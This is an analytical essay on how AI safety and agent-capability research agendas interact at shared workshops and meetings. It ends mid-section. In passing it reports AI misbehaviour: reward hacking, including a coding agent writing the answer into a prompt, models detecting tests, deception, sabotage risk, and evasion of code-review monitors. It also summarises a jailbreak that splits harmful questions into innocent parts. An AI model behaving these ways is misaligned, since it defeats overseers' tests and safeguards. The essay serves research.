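# How research agendas shift when AI safety and agent-capability researchers share venues

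## Safety research, capability research and the question of mixing them

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goals. Capability research aims to make them able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. In the field's early years, mostly different people did the two kinds of work. Now many researchers from both groups attend the same workshops, publish at the same conferences and run experiments on the same models. People in the field disagree about whether this contact changes what either group works on, and whether any change is for the better.

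Much of the contact concerns agents, defined here as AI systems that act over many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, instead of only answering questions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics for such systems, reports that the term has no widely accepted meaning and that recent proposals treat agency as a matter of degree with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A research agenda is the set of problems a group chooses to work on and the standards by which it judges success, so it can shift while the topic stays the same. A shared venue is any setting that both groups use to present, compare or judge work, including benchmarks and employers as well as workshops and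 conferences.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on where safety research stops. They defended a simple test, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They care about the boundary because it affects what researchers read, who works with whom and how people judge results. It also affects how surveys count safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 conference papers and put robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate class, outside safety. A paper on image classifiers that cope with bad data is therefore typical safety research in the first survey but falls outside safety in the second.

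### One paper, two labels

In *WebRider*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to make web agents, which operate a browser, follow their users' instructions more faithfully. They were concerned about agents that, for example, recommend a camera after ignoring the return policy the user cared about. They wrote each task down as a fixed record of the goal, the hard constraints and the evidence the agent had to collect. A run counted as a success only if it passed five checks: the agent finished, respected the hard constraints, gathered enough evidence, gave a usable answer and left no serious obstacle unresolved. On 4,096 such tasks across live websites, a strong agent finished 99.2% but passed all five checks on 38.8%. A small model trained on the corrected actions that the team's system had recorded passed all five on 50.8% of the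 test tasks, compared with 31.2% for the baseline.

Li and colleagues present this as agent research. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues at IBM measured nearly the same property in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) and called it "safety and trustworthiness". They attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in business software, including a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes a customer record. An agent scores 1 on a task if it completes the task without breaking any rules, and 0 otherwise. Three open agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so roughly 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation.

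Both scores combine rule-following with competence. An agent that doesn't finish a task gets no credit, even if it followed every rule, and an agent that finishes more tasks while breaking rules at the same rate scores higher. In the WebRider results, the strong agent met the hard constraints on 70.3% of tasks but gave a usable answer on only 42.3%, which suggests that much of the gap was due to lack of skill.

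By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test, the experiment is safety research if the team wants to spare users harm, but not if it wants a better shopping assistant. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, would lean towards calling it capability research. Their checklist includes "executing clear instructions", helpfulness and "models accessing the Internet" among the signs of a capability externality, an unintended contribution of safety research to capability progress, though they treat such signs as evidence, not proof. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, observe that common evaluations of "alignment", a central safety term, test instruction-following and helpfulness, and they doubt that these properties deserve a safety label. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper,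 Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, accepts both labels, stating that progress on the reliability and security of agents is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

### How the two groups came to overlap

Early writing on AI safety was largely philosophical and theoretical. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what a machine far more intelligent than people might do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, worked on the mathematics of idealised agents. None of this work required a trained model, and it gave machine learning researchers few experiments to run.

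In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, reframed the questions in terms of accidents, where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful, unexpected results. They set out five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It should learn to throw out candy wrappers but keep stray phones, even though its owners can check its work only occasionally (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and it should cope when habits learned in the office are dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional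 shift).

Each problem came with experiments that a machine learning group could start at once. For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech. They added that a fix that did not reduce performance on the original data "would obviously have practical value". The research could therefore serve both safety and capability from the start, and they regarded this as an attraction. They also thought that invoking superintelligence was unnecessary and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

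Engineers had worked on robustness and safe exploration well before 2016, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged, so the usual account, in which philosophy came first and experiment followed, needs some correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read much of the peer-reviewed literature as a continuation of ordinary engineering safety. The 2016 paper both translated the philosophers' worry into machine learning terms and connected it to this earlier engineering work. Stating the problems in machine learning terms did not guarantee that they fit reality well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problem definitions with real-world cases and looks for aspects that the existing frameworks handle poorly.

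*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history compiled from 323 documented events, measures the move away from theory. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. The 67% figure is based on nine events, and the compiler warns that the counts reflect how densely events were collected, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size. The same history places the turn to large neural networks in 2020 and 2021.

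Both groups then began to study language-model agents. Safety researchers could experiment on systems that pursue goals over many steps, which earlier theory had described, and capability researchers had a product to improve. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in 2020–2024 combined. The Singapore Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its priorities include benchmarks that close the gap between an agent's measured reliability and its reliability in use, which agent developers with no interest in safety would also want.

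### Three possible outcomes

Safetywashing is presenting work as safety progress when it does not improve safety more than it improves general capability. A team can do this in good faith. The test is differential safety progress, which means improvement in safety properties beyond what general capability gains alone would bring. If shared venues encourage safetywashing, they should publish more papers labelled as safety work, and a larger, better-trained model should raise the scores in those papers about as much as the proposed method does. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability across models. A method that makes agents break fewer rules at the same rate of task completion, and keeps that advantage on a stronger model, would be evidence against safetywashing. A benchmark that does not correlate with capability is weaker evidence,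 because it may not measure anything useful. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious shortcomings, some of them in what the benchmarks are said to measure.

Capability acceleration means that capability progress comes sooner than it would have without the contact. If this happens, we would expect capability teams to adopt methods from safety papers soon after meeting them, and to gain something they couldn't readily get elsewhere. The case is weaker if another group independently published the same technique at about the same time, or if a substitute works nearly as well. For example, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that simple imitation learning works nearly as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which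 trains a model towards outputs that people prefer.

*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* argues that the effect of publishing safety research should be judged against a world in which the researcher did not publish, which nobody can observe. The post also separates small improvements to existing model designs from the discovery of new ones. Its author guesses that most interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes its output, is poorly suited to making small improvements, but is less sure that this is true of discovering new designs. One reader replied that the bigger effect may be indirect, since a promising result attracts money and competition, which push people to look for more capability. Such an effect could be large without showing up in citations.

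Sharing venues could ground safety work better, so that its problems, methods and claims fit how real systems behave. If it does, safety researchers would stop studying supposed failures that never appear in working agents and start studying failures they had not predicted. Their test results would also predict what goes wrong after release. One reason to expect this improvement comes from Christiano, who argues that an alignment community that deliberately avoided every problem useful to AI developers might end up doing no engineering, and would then struggle to implement its own proposals. A safety paper's use of a popular agent benchmark is weak evidence of better grounding, because convenience would explain the choice equally well. Evidence against better grounding would include results that hold on the benchmark but fail in use, and an agenda that narrows to what current benchmarks can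 score, leaving nobody working on the dangers of more capable systems.

All three can happen at once, since one concerns the label on a piece of work, another the speed of capability research and the last the quality of safety research. If agent developers adopted the IBM score, scores might rise mainly because agents finish more tasks, and companies might advertise the rise as safety. The same effort might bring a saleable office agent to market earlier, and it would also give safety researchers a long record of the rules that agents actually break. The mixture also varies by subfield, and a single verdict on safety research as a whole would hide the differences. Ren and colleagues point to methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general, whereas scores for alignment with human preferences closely tracked capability.

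### What kinds of evidence exist

Paper counts are the easiest evidence to get. Silva and *How Much of ML Research Is About AI Safety?* both used language models to read tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, and by Silva's count the safety share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Such counts show that many safety papers now appear beside capability papers, but not that sharing venues led anyone to change research problems. Newcomers may have arrived with their topics already chosen, and some authors may have changed little except the wording of their abstracts.

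A co-authorship network links researchers who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller built one from 6,442 papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics. They filtered out papers on other subjects, so their network cannot be used to measure how often safety and capability researchers collaborate. The links also do not show which co-author proposed the research problem.

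Ren and colleagues' correlations compare models and do not take into account where researchers met. Case histories are better evidence of timing, since a historian can trace the order in which a method moved from group to group, but people seldom write up the methods that did not cross over. Only public statements give researchers' own explanations of their reasons, though they tend to come from people with something to defend. Christiano's argument that RLHF did little to speed up capability deserves consideration, but he helped to develop the method.

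None of this evidence on its own shows that sharing a venue caused a change. Suppose safety researchers who attend a workshop with agent developers publish more about agents the following year. They may have attended because they had already decided to switch. Agents may have become the obvious topic for everybody that year, and the surge in agent papers in 2025 makes that a strong rival explanation. Or the organisers may have founded the workshop because the two agendas had already converged. A comparison group, such as similar researchers who applied but did not get a place, would help to separate these possibilities if publication records were available from before and after the workshop. Where no such group exists, the next best evidence is agreement between sources with different weaknesses, such as a researcher's dated account of when they changed research problems and a publication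 record that fits those dates.

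## Workshops where both groups meet

A workshop is a short meeting, usually attached to a large conference, where researchers present recent or unfinished work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main machine learning conferences, along with ICML and NeurIPS. Its 2024 *Call for Workshops* describes workshops as an informal venue for works in progress and future directions. If contact between safety and capability researchers changes what either group works on, some signs should appear at workshops before they reach the main conferences.

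### How a workshop can steer research

Conference chairs first choose which workshops to host. *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024* (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chairs received 103 proposals and had rooms for 20. The organisers of each accepted workshop then write a call for papers listing the topics they want, and reviewers choose among the submissions. REALM (2025), a workshop on language-model agents at a computational linguistics conference in Vienna, received 71 submissions, each of which went to at least three reviewers.

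Organisers also choose the invited speakers, which may give them more influence than the call for papers does. In REALM's programme, an invited talk lasted half an hour and each of the five talks on selected papers lasted five minutes, so one invited speaker could spend longer on a single kind of failure than all five selected talks took together. Some attendees later work on a problem they heard about, and a few help run the next edition. Nikolai Rozanov, for example, published an agent method at REALM in 2025 and is among the organisers of the 2026 edition.

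Short submission windows limit how much a workshop's call for papers can influence research. The first Agents in the Wild workshop (2026), at ICLR, took submissions from 5 January to 5 February. The second Agents in the Wild workshop (2026), at ICML, allowed three weeks, from 10 April to 1 May. Few teams could plan, run and write up a new study in that time, and both workshops welcomed papers that were under review or recently accepted elsewhere. A call therefore mostly attracts existing work, and the quickest way for an author to respond is to rewrite the abstract. This makes safetywashing easy, because an author can quickly present a paper about agent performance as one about "reliable agents".

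Both workshops also took four-page papers, including follow-up experiments and modest theoretical results, so a capability researcher could try out a safety question without much work. But if a workshop leads someone to change research problems, the change should show up in papers a year or so later, not in that year's workshop papers.

### From safety workshops to agent workshops

The first of these workshops covered only safety. ICML hosted Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild in 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and NeurIPS, then called NIPS, hosted Aligned AI in 2017. From 2019, two series, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI, gave the subject a regular place at general AI conferences. NeurIPS 2022 had an ML Safety Workshop. Capability researchers at these conferences could attend the workshops, but the organisers did not ask for their papers.

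FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, runs its Alignment Workshops differently. It holds them beside large conferences, but attendance is by invitation, and the organisers pick the speakers instead of issuing a call for papers. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) dates the first workshop to the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This format gives organisers close control over which problems attendees hear about. It also leaves less of a record than an open workshop, because there are no submissions to count.

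Agent workshops combined capabilities and safety in one call. *Workshop on Large Language Models for Agents* (Chen, Tang and colleagues), held at ICLR in May 2024, invited discussion of the "methods, tasks, theories, and risks" of such agents. Separate safety workshops continued that year. The NextGenAISafety (2024) workshop at ICML asked for new safeguards, content moderation and training methods, and the Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024) at NeurIPS covered risks from generative models. NeurIPS also hosted *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* (Pan, Lee and colleagues), a workshop specifically on agents.

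Workshops covering both safety and capability became common in 2025. The description of the *Workshop on Computer Use Agents @ ICML*, on agents that operate ordinary software, mentions accuracy, safe deployment and the future of work in one sentence. Its programme included papers on both safety and capability. *Weathering the CUA Storm* (Jones, Pouliot and colleagues) sorts the security risks of these agents into seven categories, and *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, 2025) presents a way to make agents plan better.

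Two workshops held in Montreal in October 2025 had both "capabilities" and "safety" in their titles. IVADO, a Quebec research consortium, ran the four-day *Assessing and Improving the Capabilities and Safety of Agents* to bring together what it called "two critical threads" of agent development. It opened with a talk by Ruslan Salakhutdinov on multimodal autonomous agents, according to *Remarks from IVADO’s First Workshop on Improving the Capabilities and Safety of Agents* (Tur, 2025). The next day's programme ranged from complex reasoning and embodied models to privacy and trusted software engineering (IVADO, *Évaluer et améliorer les capacités et la sécurité des agents*, 2025). Huan Sun then covered both the safety risks of computer-use agents and the failures of transformers, the standard language-model design, to generalise. Four days after the IVADO workshop ended, the COLM 2025 Workshop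 on AI Agents (2025), subtitled *Capabilities and Safety*, met in the same city. Its speakers included Anthropic's head of safeguards and researchers with posts at All Hands and AG2, which develop agent software.

By April 2026 a researcher at ICLR could choose among several such workshops. Agents in the Wild met on the same day as the Agentic AI in the Wild workshop (2025), which had issued its call the previous December. The Workshop on Lifelong Agent (2026) called for agents that keep learning while their alignment stays stable. Some organisers now also criticise the emphasis on capability. The call in ACL's *Agent Behavior Workshop @ COLM 2026* (2026) argues that capability-centred work sidesteps how agents achieve their results. Saab Mansour, one of the workshop's two contacts, had co-written two papers at REALM in 2025, one on generating training dialogues and one on simulating shoppers.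 The second already compared agents' behaviour with people's, so the workshop looks more like an extension of Mansour's earlier interest than a change of direction.

The same people recur across these events. Dawn Song of Berkeley helped organise the ICLR 2024 workshop, the NeurIPS 2024 one and the first Agents in the Wild, and was an invited speaker at the second. Xinyun Chen, the first-named organiser in 2024, returned for the second Agents in the Wild, by then at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Bo Li of the University of Illinois helped organise the NeurIPS and COLM workshops. *Agents in the Wild*, by Song, Wang and colleagues, described their workshop as the "first dedicated venue" for the safety of agents in the wild, although Song had co-organised one on safe and trustworthy agents sixteen months earlier. A small group wrote many of the calls, so several workshops with similar calls are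 weaker evidence of a broad change than they seem.

### What organisers ask for and what they get

The table counts topics in two calls, and papers and talks at one workshop. It sorts papers by their abstracts, and talks and call topics by their wording alone. "Safety" covers attacks, misbehaviour, privacy, fairness, transparency, factual errors, oversight and liability. "Mixed" items combine a safety concern with something else, or describe a performance problem in safety terms.

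| Items | Total | Safety | Mixed | Performance and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in the COLM 2025 call | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Topics in both 2026 calls for Agents in the Wild | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Papers in REALM's 2025 proceedings | 34 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Short talks by authors at REALM 2025 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The COLM 2025 Workshop on AI Agents (2025) had safety in its title, but only two of the seven topics in its call mention safety or alignment, and one of those lists alignment between human–agent interaction and personalisation. Agents in the Wild has the subtitle *Safety, Security, and Beyond*, and its call is more evenly divided between safety and capability topics. The organisers ask for work on safe and secure agents in their introduction, but an author could submit a paper mostly about performance under "post-training and adapting agents" or "agent systems and infrastructure".

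*Proceedings of the 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models* (REALM; Kamalloo, Gontier and colleagues, 2025) contains the 34 papers that reviewers accepted. One describes an attack by Devansh Srivastav and Xiao Zhang, who built a team of agents that splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, gets a model to answer each one and combines the answers. The attack often succeeded more than 90% of the time on models including GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two papers deal with governance, one on legal liability for agents and the other on how public bodies oversee them. No paper's main experiment tests whether an agent pursues goals its user doesn't want.

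Most of the other 30 papers are about making agents score higher on some task. In one, a customer-service agent's success rate rose from 68.3% to 82.6% after its developers redesigned the tools it used. A few only report how models behave, such as whether they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by Ohav Barbi, Ori Yoran and Mor Geva, shows how easily capability research can adopt safety vocabulary. Its "rogue" agent is a team member that makes a mistake, such as ending a shared game too early because it is confused. The researchers monitored each agent as it chose an action and intervened when an error looked likely, without training the agents to avoid errors. The teams' performance rose by up to 20%, depending on the task. Safety researchers might use a similar method to stop an agent from doing harm, but the experiments measured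 success at the task and don't show whether the monitor would catch an agent that was trying to deceive it. The paper isn't really safetywashing, since its title mentions collaboration, but citing its result as evidence that monitors can control misaligned agents could be.

REALM's short talks focused more on safety than its papers did. Judging by their titles, two of the five talks concerned security or bad behaviour, one on the attack by Srivastav and Zhang and the other on reasoning models that become free-riders in games where players contribute to a common pot. Three of the five, including the one on free-riders, are not in the proceedings, which therefore give an incomplete picture of the workshop. Five talks are too few to say much, but the difference is consistent with the organisers giving safety more prominence than it had among the archived papers.

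The organisers' language changed for the second edition. The REALM (2025) call opened with the spread of agents to web navigation, protein discovery, cybersecurity and scientific research. REALM (2026) lists safety and security as one of seven research directions and describes the broader challenge as turning capabilities into "dependable systems". The workshop also grew. The archive of *The 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models (REALM)* and its successor lists 35 entries for 2025, including front matter, and 107 for 2026. With that growth, an unchanged share of safety papers would mean about nine instead of three. The share of safety papers is therefore a better test of a shift in the agenda than their number, and the new wording does not establish that the share rose.

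The Agents in the Wild workshop kept the same twelve topics, word for word, between April and July 2026, but the organisers changed their reasons for holding it and the speakers they invited. According to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026), the first edition drew 235 submissions, and a second was needed partly because new tools such as OpenClaw let agents interact in communities with little human oversight. The organisers hoped to "formalize open research problems" and establish a research agenda. Speakers at the first edition came from safety organisations, including LawZero and the Center for AI Safety, and from Amazon, Scale AI and Google DeepMind. The first two invited talks were Liu (2026), *From LLMs to Agents*, on evaluation, and Wang (2026), *Frontiers of Agentic AI*. A later panel, Davis, Jain and colleagues (2026), *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents*, returned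 to the workshop's main subject. The second edition announced Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song alongside researchers from NVIDIA and Together AI. NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* is again meant to cover both foundational and emerging challenges. The unchanged topic list suggests that within one year the organisers were building an audience for an agenda they already had.

Sometimes a single paper combines capability and safety research. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 16 papers selected for talks. One describes a self-improving system that optimises code for AI chips. Another, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, examines performance and alignment together, as its title indicates. A third, *GT-HarmBench*, tests models in strategic games and finds that models which behave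 well alone will escalate a simulated arms race where a person would step back. It was presented again in July at FAR.AI's meeting in Seoul.

### Seoul, July 2026

FAR.AI held its Seoul workshop on 6 July alongside ICML, with nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. According to FAR.AI's own account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the common theme was reliable measurement and enforceable standards. Three talks are most relevant to what safety researchers gain from contact with capability work.

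Noam Brown of OpenAI spoke about test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on one cybersecurity test and its predecessor scored 79%, but the predecessor had used more thinking time. When Brown plotted each model's score against its thinking time, the gap between them was large.

A single score can therefore be falsely reassuring in safety testing. Suppose a company tests whether a new model is dangerously good at hacking, gives it a modest thinking budget, and releases it because it scores below the company's danger threshold. A user who pays for much more thinking may then get a model well above the threshold. Testers can't solve this by letting the model think until its score stops rising, because in data from the UK's AI Security Institute, the newest models were still improving after tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that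 models read and write). Brown proposed testing at several thinking budgets and extrapolating the curve, and he wanted companies' safety frameworks to account for thinking time.

This supports the idea that contact with capability researchers makes safety work better grounded. Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, told safety evaluators a fact about how such models behave that changes what a good test looks like. The evidence would be stronger if evaluators had changed their procedures after the talk, or if they could not have learned the same thing from published curves. The talk probably did little to speed up capability research, since AI companies already know that their models do better with more thinking.

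Stephan Rabanser of Princeton argued for certifying agents as engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, on several qualities at once, and proposed consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. Across recent generations of models, agents' accuracy on his benchmarks rose steadily while their reliability stayed nearly flat. They had become good at handling faulty tools, but rewording a request could still make them fail. He added that a fully automated agent must be much more reliable than a tool whose user can catch its mistakes.

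Rabanser's result suggests that a company can't present ordinary capability progress as progress on reliability, because reliability has so far not kept pace with capability. A method that raised these reliability scores could therefore reasonably count as differential progress, at least until newer models began to raise them anyway. Whether it is also safety progress depends on which quality it improves. A shopping agent that gives the same answer twice is a better product, but it isn't necessarily safe, because an agent can be consistently harmful.

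Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said that reliability has to become more like a capability. Developers can increase capability by adding computing power and data, but they have no such recipe for reliability. They have many partial methods, but few in which they could usefully invest billions. Reliability is also hard to measure, because there are no standard benchmarks and the failures that matter are rare. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one deleted database per 100,000 runs, a tester would therefore need about 300,000 clean runs that resemble real use.

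Gleave therefore wants developers to build systems from parts that they can test separately, state safety properties in advance and check them, and use probes to look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. He would like a technical standard that assures safety with more than 99% confidence. His team's attacks on leading companies' models illustrate why a good overall result isn't enough. They now rarely get past all of a system's safeguards, but they often find that every layer except one has failed, so one new attack could break the whole system.

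His proposal could lead to all three outcomes. It would ground safety work in failures that users actually encounter. It could also speed up capability progress, because in Gleave's view unreliability is one of the main obstacles to real-world use, and solving it would make agents more valuable and attract more investment. And if "reliability" became a selling point, companies would have a reason to advertise whichever part of it was easiest to improve. Separate scores would make that harder. Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute reported that a joint study with Singapore, covering twelve scenarios, found that an agent can complete its task flawlessly while leaking sensitive data. A combined score like the one in IBM's ST-WebAgentBench would not separate task completion from data leakage.

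Other talks at Seoul illustrate how work moved between the groups. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT asked a coding agent to improve a prompt for a toy planning problem, and the agent wrote the answer into the prompt. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this kind of cheating in 2016, with their example of an imaginary robot that switches off its vision. Hadfield-Menell said that he and the safety field had still been slow to take the problem seriously. Maksym Andriushchenko presented PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train other models and uses a judge to catch those that cheat.

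The work most likely to count as a contribution to capability came from Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich. In his method, a model answers a user, revises its answer in light of the user's reaction, and is then trained on the revision. Krause reported that this improved models that had already been through standard alignment training. Companies that run chatbots and keep records of user complaints might want the method, but FAR.AI's account contains no evidence that the workshop led them to adopt it sooner.

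FAR.AI also concludes in its summary that reliability is the "underserved frontier" of the field. Its leader said something similar in the opening panel, and two other speakers, Chris Cundy and Kellin Pelrine, work there. The summary shows what the organisers want people to work on, but is weaker evidence that the attendees agreed.

### San Diego, seven months earlier

The previous December, FAR.AI brought more than 300 people to San Diego for two days before NeurIPS. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), the main subject was evidence that leading models already deceived people, gamed tests and could be jailbroken, meaning that prompts could get round their safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that signs of a model recognising a test had risen from 1–2% in one model to 20.6% in experimental ones. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said his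 team could still break every system, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. He credited the improvement to engineering effort, not to more intelligent models.

Speakers in Seoul focused more on how to measure safety and what standard to demand. Some of this shift probably reflects real change, since Gleave had reported universal jailbreaks of leading models at the San Diego meeting but said in Seoul that his team now seldom managed a complete one. But Anka Reuel and Daniel Kang had already spoken about poor benchmarks in San Diego, and Gleave had argued there for safety techniques good enough to give companies a competitive advantage. The two meetings also differed in length, size and speakers. A comparison of their themes is therefore better evidence of one organiser's choices than of trends in the field.

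The San Diego meeting had more speakers from AI companies than the Seoul one. The San Diego account lists ten speakers and panellists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the Seoul account lists two from large model developers, Brown and Jiayu Shen of Alibaba. Most of the ten spoke about safety, so their presence doesn't mean that capability researchers had joined the discussion. Judging by their one-line descriptions, six of the 18 lightning talks were about AI agents. These six concerned security, privacy, weak benchmarks or hidden pitfalls, and none offered a way to make agents more capable. An invitation-only safety meeting can thus cover agents at length without giving safety and capability research equal time, which the agent workshops at least try to do.

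One talk came close to shared work. Maja Trębacz described how OpenAI uses a model to review all the code changes its staff propose. She presented this as a layer of oversight, needed because AI writes code faster than people can check it. She reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, which suggests that the reviewer is useful but doesn't show how many dangerous changes it catches. She also warned that developers might rely on it too much and that models might learn to evade it.

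Sam Bowman of Anthropic gave better evidence that the research was grounded in real deployments. His team spent six months on a 60-page report about how the company's Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage its users or developers, and identified nine ways this could lead to catastrophe. The team ran into constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described the clearest change of agenda at either meeting. His interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer models completely, but it has turned to more modest work that it can test on current models. By his account, an Anthropic study of a Claude model that recognised when it was being tested influenced this decision. In that study, activation steering, a simple technique that changes a model's behaviour by directly adjusting its internal activity, worked better than more complex methods.

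## Meetings, joint papers and employers

Neel Nanda could have learned about the Anthropic study by reading it. A meeting affects a research agenda only if it does something that reading doesn't. Economists who study science have tried to measure what meetings add. Their best evidence comes from political science, medicine and a Paris science campus, where a storm, a random draw and a building project, respectively, determined who met whom.

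### How contact changes what people study

A safety researcher who wants to test a monitor on a working coding agent needs to find someone who builds such agents, has time to spare and likes the question, and a list of publications shows little of this. Economists call the effort of finding such a collaborator a search cost. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, distinguishes search costs from execution costs, which come later, when partners coordinate their work and pass complicated knowledge to each other. A workshop mostly lowers search costs, whereas a shared building or employer lowers both.

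Contact also spreads tools. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) describe how the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear two researchers present their computer models of chromosomes at a conference in 2013. He realised that his laboratory's methods could improve the models and approached the researchers after the talk. Their three laboratories published a joint paper in *Science* five years later.

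Standards of success can spread in the same way without changing the topics researchers study, though this is harder to observe. Lane and colleagues point out that scientists take their ideas of rigorous work and a good career from others in their field. A safety researcher who spends time among agent developers may come to feel that every paper needs a score on a well-known benchmark. A developer whose papers go to safety reviewers may start to report how often an agent breaks rules.

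A new job or office can also change what a researcher works on. The economist Robert Solow planned a career in statistics and econometrics until he got an office near Paul Samuelson's and began talking to him regularly. After that, Solow recalled, it was "impossible not to find my interests moving toward more straight economics".

Solow's story is about influence, where the setting changes the researcher. Selection produces the same publication record, but the researcher changes first and then picks a setting to match, as when someone who has already decided to work on agents signs up for an agent workshop.

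Selection can account for much of the link between proximity and collaboration. On the Jussieu campus in Paris, which Catalini studied, pairs of laboratories in the same building were once 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as other pairs. Asbestos removal then forced the laboratories to move, with little regard for whom they wanted as neighbours, and the advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant 14%. Much of the original advantage probably arose because laboratories that already worked together were neighbours, although the drop may also reflect the time new neighbours need to start a project.

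### When chance decides who meets

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The published programme listed everyone who would have attended. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) measures how often the people on that list later wrote papers together, and compares this with the participants of the 2009, 2010 and 2011 meetings. It then subtracts the change over the same years at a similar conference in the Midwest, held in April, before the storm. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both conferences equally.

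The data covered 17,467 academics. To filter out most projects already under way, Campos and colleagues excluded pairs who had already written a paper together for the meeting, and waited a year before counting working papers and more than two years before counting journal articles. Normally, about 16% of participants went on to write with another participant. The cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly one sixth.

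The lost collaborations were mainly between people at different institutions. Total output didn't detectably change, and there is weak evidence that people who missed the meeting found other co-authors. The conference therefore seems to have affected who worked together more than how much they produced.

Campos and colleagues also conclude that conferences mainly connect people who already work on similar topics. In the full sample, the cancellation roughly halved the chance of co-writing with someone from the same broad theme and had no clear effect on co-writing across themes. But that sample includes co-authors who may never have planned to travel. Among sole authors, chairs and discussants, who almost certainly intended to come, the drop in co-writing within themes was half as large and not statistically significant, so the conclusion about topics is less certain than the overall result.

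The same storm also affected how much attention papers got. De Leon and McQuillin found in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. A meeting can thus affect which ideas other researchers pick up even if nobody finds a new co-author there.

Harvard Medical School ran a true experiment in 2012, when it offered $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging and required applicants to attend one of three evening events. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes how the organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, who spent 90 minutes discussing one another's posters. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters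 and contact details from all three evenings. Because everyone had the same written information, comparing pairs who shared a room with pairs who didn't isolates the effect of meeting beyond that of reading.

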